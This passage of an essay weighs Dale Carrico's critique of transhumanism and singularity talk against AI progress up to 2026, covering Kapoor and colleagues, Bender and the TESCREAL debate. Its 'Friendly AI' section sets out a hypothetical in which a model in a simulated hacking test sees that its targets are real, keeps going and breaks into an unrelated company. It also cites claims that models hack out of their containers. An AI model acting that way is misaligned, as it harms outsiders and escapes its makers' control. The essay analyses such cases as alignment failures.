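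A campaigner can take a position between those two by pushing for research that most people approve of but hardly anyone funds. Carrico seems to have recognised one such case. On the day of the reply to Prisco, Amor Mundi also carried a friendly notice of a course by Hughes on the "Longevity Dividend", the argument for public research into ageing.

The most searching reply came from Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist with a Mormon background, who considered Carrico better acquainted with transhumanism than any other opponent that he knew of. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) agreed that nobody will ever encounter an absolute superlative, but thought the same was true of absolute limits, and declined to share what he called Carrico's "faith in human finitude". Cannon believes in a God who keeps progressing in knowledge and power. Carrico's argument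 about incoherence works against a God with unlimited attributes, but has much less force against a God, or a human being, who merely keeps improving.

Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, then responded to the charge of cultishness. He accepted that superlativity was nonsense and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it. He also considered the supposedly cult-like features a strength, because myth and beauty can move people who would otherwise do nothing. He was willing to bet that something like transhumanism or Mormonism would outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". Cannon and Carrico largely agree about what energizes the movement but disagree about whether it is bad.

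### "Robot Cult"

Carrico usually called this movement the "Robot Cult" and its members "Robot Cultists" awaiting a "Robot God". In April 2009 he told readers of Amor Mundi that scientists outside the movement did not take seriously the claims of Kurzweil or of Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines that could build almost anything. In the same post he called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most closely associated with Friendly AI, an "atrocity exhibition", a remark that seems aimed at him personally rather than at general tendencies.

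A writer on the Futurisms blog of The New Atlantis, which was also critical of transhumanism, called one of Carrico's rants "pretty much spot-on" but thought it unwise to label transhumanists a robot cult. The writer argued that more transhumanists wanted biological enhancement than wanted robots, that the comparison with cults was mostly wrong, and that repeating it made Carrico sound as insular as the people he was criticizing. Commenters on the post disagreed about a central doctrine more openly than cults usually allow, with one insisting that AI was basic to the whole project and a cryonicist replying that AI was a delusion he could do without.

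P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* was more favorable to Carrico. Its author had come to a similar view of transhumanism as a disguised religion while working on a documentary in the 1990s, and thought Carrico's points "very valid and important". He admitted that the harsh style made Carrico "reviled by transhumanist supporters", and said that he would rather work with the democratically minded ones. Carrico taught students to anticipate objections, but his name-calling made that harder to do because opponents could focus their replies on his manners, as Prisco did.

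### Does the resemblance to religion matter?

A belief can be true even if it resembles a religious one and comforts the people who hold it. A commenter on *Superlative Church* made roughly this objection in 2007, writing that Carrico had never explained why the transhumanists' predictions were wrong, or why being like a cult was bad if the group did no harm. Another reader answered that Carrico had never called the predictions impossible.

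The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) made a similar point in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a reply to "Know Thy Futurist", a *Boston Review* essay that sorted futurists into four groups. He did not mention Carrico. Alexander complained that the essay described the futurists' sex, race and wealth at length but gave no argument about whether a singularity would happen. Carrico pays far more attention to what futurists write, so the criticism only partly applies to him, but it does apply wherever he concludes that a belief is false because it is appealing.

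Carrico deliberately avoided arguing about the science. When the biologist Athena Andreadis complained that the *Existenz* issue included no practising scientists, Carrico (2014) replied that a scientific rebuttal can make a bad idea look respectable, because scientists are polite and believers will seize on any admission that something is possible in the long run. He added that debunking doesn't explain why the idea caught on. Andreadis mostly agreed, but thought that popular audiences still needed the debunking, and Carrico conceded the point.

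The critique therefore depends on someone else having already done the debunking. Carrico relied on scientific consensus, and in 2009 told transhumanists to look at how rarely scientists cited their heroes. A layperson could reasonably defer to experts in this way, but a consensus can change, and nobody can detect that change from the resemblance to religion. The charge is also easy to turn around. In November 2009 The New Atlantis accused Anissimov of bringing up religion to avoid debating his critics.

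Carrico's best answer is that his critique is mainly about the harm superlative talk does now, not whether its predictions will come true. He is an atheist who doesn't object to private faith unless believers present it as science or try to make it prevail over politics. Prisco denied that the talk had any effect, saying the Robot God was too far off to affect his opinions on healthcare. Carrico offered three examples in *Superlative Church*: programmers who expect thinking machines write software that "corrects" what authors meant to say; dreams and nightmares of immortality distort debates about medicine; and people fight over whether public money for "nanotechnology" should go to existing work on tiny materials or to Drexler's machines. The third is the most convincing, because the two kinds of research compete for the same money. The first is a guess about programmers' motives, and Prisco,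 who believed in AI, said that he hated those programs and switched the feature off.

Carrico went further in a passage that the P2P Foundation reproduced. He argued that even if something like radical life extension arrived, it would come through piecemeal struggles among the people affected, and that futurologists debating it years in advance would not clarify any of them. His first point is persuasive whether or not the predictions are correct, because somebody would still have to decide who gets the treatment and who pays for it. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable, as Anissimov nearly did, makes those decisions harder to see.

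The second half is too strong. Alexander points to the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, whose organisers cared mostly about the far future. They invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, gave the subject plenty of time, and called for work on both near and distant problems in their closing principles. Concern about the far future does not seem to have crowded out present problems there.

Whether worrying about superintelligence is a distraction also depends on how likely superintelligence is. Suppose the people of a town keep talking about the dam upstream while the school roof leaks. A critic could explain very well why floods grip the imagination, and which residents enjoy the meetings, without learning whether the town has its priorities wrong. To find that out, someone has to inspect the dam, which for superintelligence means looking at what machines can do.

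## Carrico on artificial intelligence, and how the claims have fared

Carrico's most careful argument about AI takes up only a couple of paragraphs of the 2013 *Existenz* essay, but the pages before them prepare for it. The argument starts with the word "technology" and concludes that nobody should expect a superintelligence any time soon. Some of its steps are claims about what machines can do, which can be tested directly against the events of 2026. Others are about who decides what people do with machines, and that question remains open even if the machines improve.

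### From "technology" to a pile of sand

Carrico argues that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular tools and techniques, some in use, some in landfill and some awaiting venture capital. People stop noticing the old ones, such as clothes and language, so the word "technology" comes to mean whatever still seems new. Carrico quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio's joke that technology is anything invented since you turned 13. Since technology in general doesn't exist, it can't accelerate. Carrico grants that some lines of research are speeding up for now, but says that talk of "accelerating change" hides the others that are slowing down or have vanished.

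The word matters to Carrico because, as the geographer David Harvey had argued, people who treat technology as an agent lose sight of the people who make it and fight over it. For example, when a company decides to replace its staff, newspapers may report that automation replaced them.

Progress raises a similar problem, because people can make progress only towards some end, such as equality or a higher gross domestic product, and they disagree about ends. Carrico quotes C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that what we call man's power over nature is a power that some people hold and may or may not let others profit from. Anyone who calls progress inevitable skips the questions of what it is progress towards and who will benefit. Carrico thinks this suits people with unpopular aims, because they never have to defend them.

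AI is Carrico's first example of a supposedly inevitable development. Carrico writes that its champions had "always only failed" when they expected it to arrive soon. In Carrico's view, they also had a reductive idea of intelligence, which left out intuition, social life, the body and history, and they ignored that the brain is much more like a gland than a computer. Carrico says futurists thought none of this mattered because of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. They reasoned that computers would keep getting more powerful, so a human-level AI would come sooner or later, and a superhuman one soon after. Carrico answered that if the futurists' assumptions were as wrong as they seemed, Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand, or even of abacuses.

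Adding more of something doesn't make it think, and a warehouse of chips with no software isn't intelligent, so the comparison with a pile of sand is sound. But a singularitarian could accept it and reply that cheaper computing lets researchers try more designs, including some that need a great deal of computing to work at all. The comparison therefore adds little by itself, and the argument depends on the failed forecasts and the reductive idea of intelligence.

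Carrico also lists other things that people once called inevitable, such as nuclear electricity too cheap to meter, the paperless office and the leisure that automation would bring. Nuclear power cost far more than its promoters had promised, but automation did raise productivity. Carrico says the gains went to the rich because strong unions and progressive taxes were absent. That example supports his view of progress, since the technology worked and society shared the results badly, but it gives no reason to think that AI will fail.

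The essay ends by contrasting "futurity" with "The Future". Carrico uses "futurity" for the openness of the present, which exists because many people with different interests are acting in it at once. The idea owes a lot to Arendt's concept of natality, in which every act is a little like a birth because nobody can know in advance what will come of it. The Future is a picture that someone draws today, full of their own hopes and fears, and then describes as where everyone is going. In a Twitter thread, Carrico (2016) reduced this to a slogan, "Every futurism is a retro-futurism", meaning roughly that futurists imagine much more of what the powerful already have and call it progress.

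Sceptics ought to be careful too, because if nobody can foresee what people will do, nobody can foresee that they will fail to build a superintelligence. Carrico comes close to admitting this in a passage on Arendt about how we cannot know what we are capable of, but the remark about the pile of sand is still a forecast.

### The forecasts

In 2013 it was fair to say that AI's promoters had a bad record, and the linguist Noam Chomsky was skeptical of them too. Under the 2016 thread, which Carrico had reposted on Amor Mundi, a reader copied out an answer Chomsky had given at a British Academy event two years earlier. Chomsky said that throughout his roughly 60 years at MIT he had heard that computers would do one thing or another in six months. He thought that programs that won at chess or on quiz shows were of no intellectual interest, and that nobody had any grasp of how to make a program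 do the creative things that every four-year-old does.

A run of failures is some evidence that success is impossible, but it would look the same a year before a success. The run that Carrico relied on has ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

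Kapoor and colleagues also supply the best evidence for scepticism. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, where answers can't simply be checked, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on tasks with verifiable answers. Sceptics can still say that today's systems fall short of superintelligence, though they can no longer claim that AI has a record of nothing but failure.

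Carrico was right that computing power alone would not be enough, since researchers also had to work out how to train neural networks that could use it. But the training took enormous amounts of computing, much as the people who invoked Moore's Law had expected.

Carrico seems to have published nothing about AI since 2022, so it is unclear whether any of this has changed Carrico's mind.

### The nature of intelligence

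Carrico's complaint that AI's champions had a reductive idea of intelligence was partly a prediction. If they misunderstood what intelligence is, they would presumably fail to build it. That prediction has not held up well. Engineers have built systems that keep getting better at tasks with checkable answers, without first needing a good account of human intuition or social life, or deciding whether the brain is more like a gland or a computer.

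But Carrico was also making a point about what people are, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The 2016 thread lists several reductions that Carrico found throughout futurist writing: culture to biology, biology to computation, and history to technological progress. Carrico objected to people who treated a figure of speech, such as the brain as a computer, as the explanation of intelligence. Carrico never held that intelligence was supernatural, and accepted that science might explain it one day.

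Arendt had gone further in *The Human Condition*, in a passage that Carrico reproduced in 2009. She readily accepted that the new electronic machines had far more brain power than people. She concluded that Hobbes and others were wrong to consider calculating consequences the highest human capacity, because this sort of brain power could not build a shared public world. On this view, a machine could not build one by calculating better.

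I think this version of the argument holds up, but it no longer gives any reason to expect that machines will fail at a particular task. If we call something intelligent only when it takes part in a common life with other people, then a machine that isn't intelligent might still do science, write laws and plan wars better than anyone, and people who worry about superintelligence would be just as worried as before.

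The argument is more useful as advice about what to build. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues complain that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is "social and relational". Engineers who hold that vision aim to match or replace individual people, which tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. Siddarth and her colleagues would prefer systems that help people create and cooperate. One can agree with this and still expect autonomous systems to work very well, and the complaint is more pressing if they do.

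### Is there such a thing as AI?

Carrico's point about "technology" closely resembles the linguist Emily Bender's argument that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. According to Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and colleagues needed in 1955 to tie together the various problems they wanted a funder to pay for. Today it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. Giving them all one name suggests that a single machine can do everything, so one program's successes make another look better than it is.

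This is good advice for anyone reading a press release. If a company says that AI will cure cancer, it helps to ask which program it means and what that program has done. But it is a weaker argument against general-purpose machines than it was in 2013. People can now use the same large language model to write software, translate a letter and draft a research paper, so a particular technology can have very general uses even if there is no such thing as technology in general.

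AI can also speed up its own development, at least to some extent, if it is doing AI research. Carrico pictured many lines of research that speed up and stall more or less separately. That describes clothes and nuclear power better than a tool that researchers use to improve the tool itself. Kapoor and colleagues doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, but they take this possibility seriously enough to make measuring it their first research question.

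### Friendly AI and network security

When Carrico described Friendly AI as an inflated form of network security, no machine was capable enough for the difference between the two to matter much. The difference is easier to describe now.

Suppose testers ask an AI model to attack some computers and tell it that everything is a simulation, but a setup mistake has left the model connected to the internet. The model finds signs that its targets are real, continues anyway, and breaks into a company that has nothing to do with the test.

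The connection should not have been there, and without it no outsider would have been harmed. This is the mundane kind of problem that Carrico wanted people to work on. But the connection explains only how the model could reach real systems, not why it carried on after the warning signs. That was a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not act as its makers intended. Fixing only the network would leave the model just as reckless, and another configuration mistake could let it cause harm again.

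So Friendly AI is hard to dismiss as only network security in grander language. Its advocates worried about a capable machine that would pursue its assigned goal without regard for what anyone had meant by it, and a better firewall does not change how a machine pursues its goal. But a model could behave this recklessly without being a superintelligence, so a break-in of this kind would be little evidence of how bad the problem could get.

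Some critics of science-fiction scenarios have already adjusted their views. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, uses the term "Skynet fallacy" for the habit of imagining AI disasters as they happen in films. Like Carrico, Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that such scenarios mainly express fear and don't point to any realistic policy. But Butterick also considers it plausible that AI models will hack their way out of their containers, and says that they already do. In 2024 he had predicted that a failure of alignment was a much likelier cause of catastrophe than a malignant machine. His position suggests that a critic can dislike the Robot God as much as Carrico did and still think that somebody should work on alignment.

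### Who sets the pace

Carrico's political claims don't depend on AI failing. Kapoor and colleagues show this fairly clearly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but reject the idea that superintelligence will make everything else irrelevant. They think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the capabilities themselves.

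Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether trials could be faster without being less safe, and how regulators would have to change. Carrico's essay similarly lists what stands between a discovery and its benefits, including funding, testing, regulation, maintenance and fair distribution. Carrico used the list to argue that progress was never inevitable, while Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles more as things to improve.

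They also call the belief that superintelligence will override institutions "technological determinism", and note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics hold it as firmly as its chief executives do. Carrico had said much the same about transhumanists and bioconservatives. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species.

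Kapoor and colleagues call the obstacles "bottlenecks", a word Carrico would probably dislike because it implies that the technology ought to get through. Some delays are just obstacles, but others are democratic, because people have thought about a technology and decided that they don't want it yet. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that people also defend existing arrangements out of habit or self-interest, and they cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

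Both views face a harder problem. Carrico's alternative to The Future is many people arguing and bargaining over what to do next, which assumes that their decisions will make a difference. They will as long as machines do what people have decided, but people who worry about a misaligned superintelligence fear that machines will stop doing so. If they are right, democratic politics depends partly on alignment, which is therefore not a distraction from it. Carrico's essay leaves no room for alignment, while Kapoor and colleagues keep it as one of several defences, though they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

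Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that doubting AI's abilities also has a political downside. He writes that the left has mostly refused to engage with AI, having convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. He quotes the magazine *n+1* as saying, as Carrico easily could have, that the word "intelligence" was the industry's greatest feat of marketing. Carrico wanted the public to argue about who owns new technology and who bears the risks, but people who believe that a technology doesn't work are unlikely to join that argument.

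### TESCREAL

The best-known recent critique of this kind is by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that they needed a short name for the cluster of ideologies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

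In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind this race grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the movement still has many of the eugenicists' prejudices and uses the language of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a "presumably all-knowing system".

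Carrico had also treated these movements as related, accused them of eugenics and compared their hopes to religion. The phrase "all-knowing" recalls the omniscience he found behind superintelligence. But he directed the charge of eugenics at anyone who would set a standard of human improvement for others, whereas Gebru and Torres make a historical claim about where the ideas came from, which a historian could refute without refuting Carrico's charge.

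There is no good evidence that Carrico influenced them. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Sirius, Torres described first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and soon publishing a critique of it. Carrico was blogging about the same people at the time, but so were others. The nearest thing to a link is Alexander Thomas's *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), in which Thomas credits Carrico with coining "technoprogressive", discusses two of Carrico's essays, and thanks Torres among those who read the thesis, related articles or drafts. That shows that scholars in this field still read Carrico, but not that Torres did before 2023.

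Thomas does supply evidence for one of Carrico's predictions. Carrico feared that powerful interests would take up a diluted version of a tiny movement's beliefs. Thomas describes transhumanism as popular among technology billionaires, and cites the historian Elise Bohan, herself a transhumanist, on the billions of dollars now going to projects and think tanks with transhumanist leanings. Carrico predicted this better than the critics who told him to ignore the movement because it was too marginal to spend years on.

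The weakness of both critiques is that grouping people together can hide their disagreements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. James Hughes, Carrico's old ally at the IEET, and Eli Sennesh have gone further, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines incompatible philosophies. The most important disagreement now is between people who want to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and people who think it would probably kill everyone. The two groups may have read the same novels and belonged to the same mailing lists, but they will give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to slow AI down.
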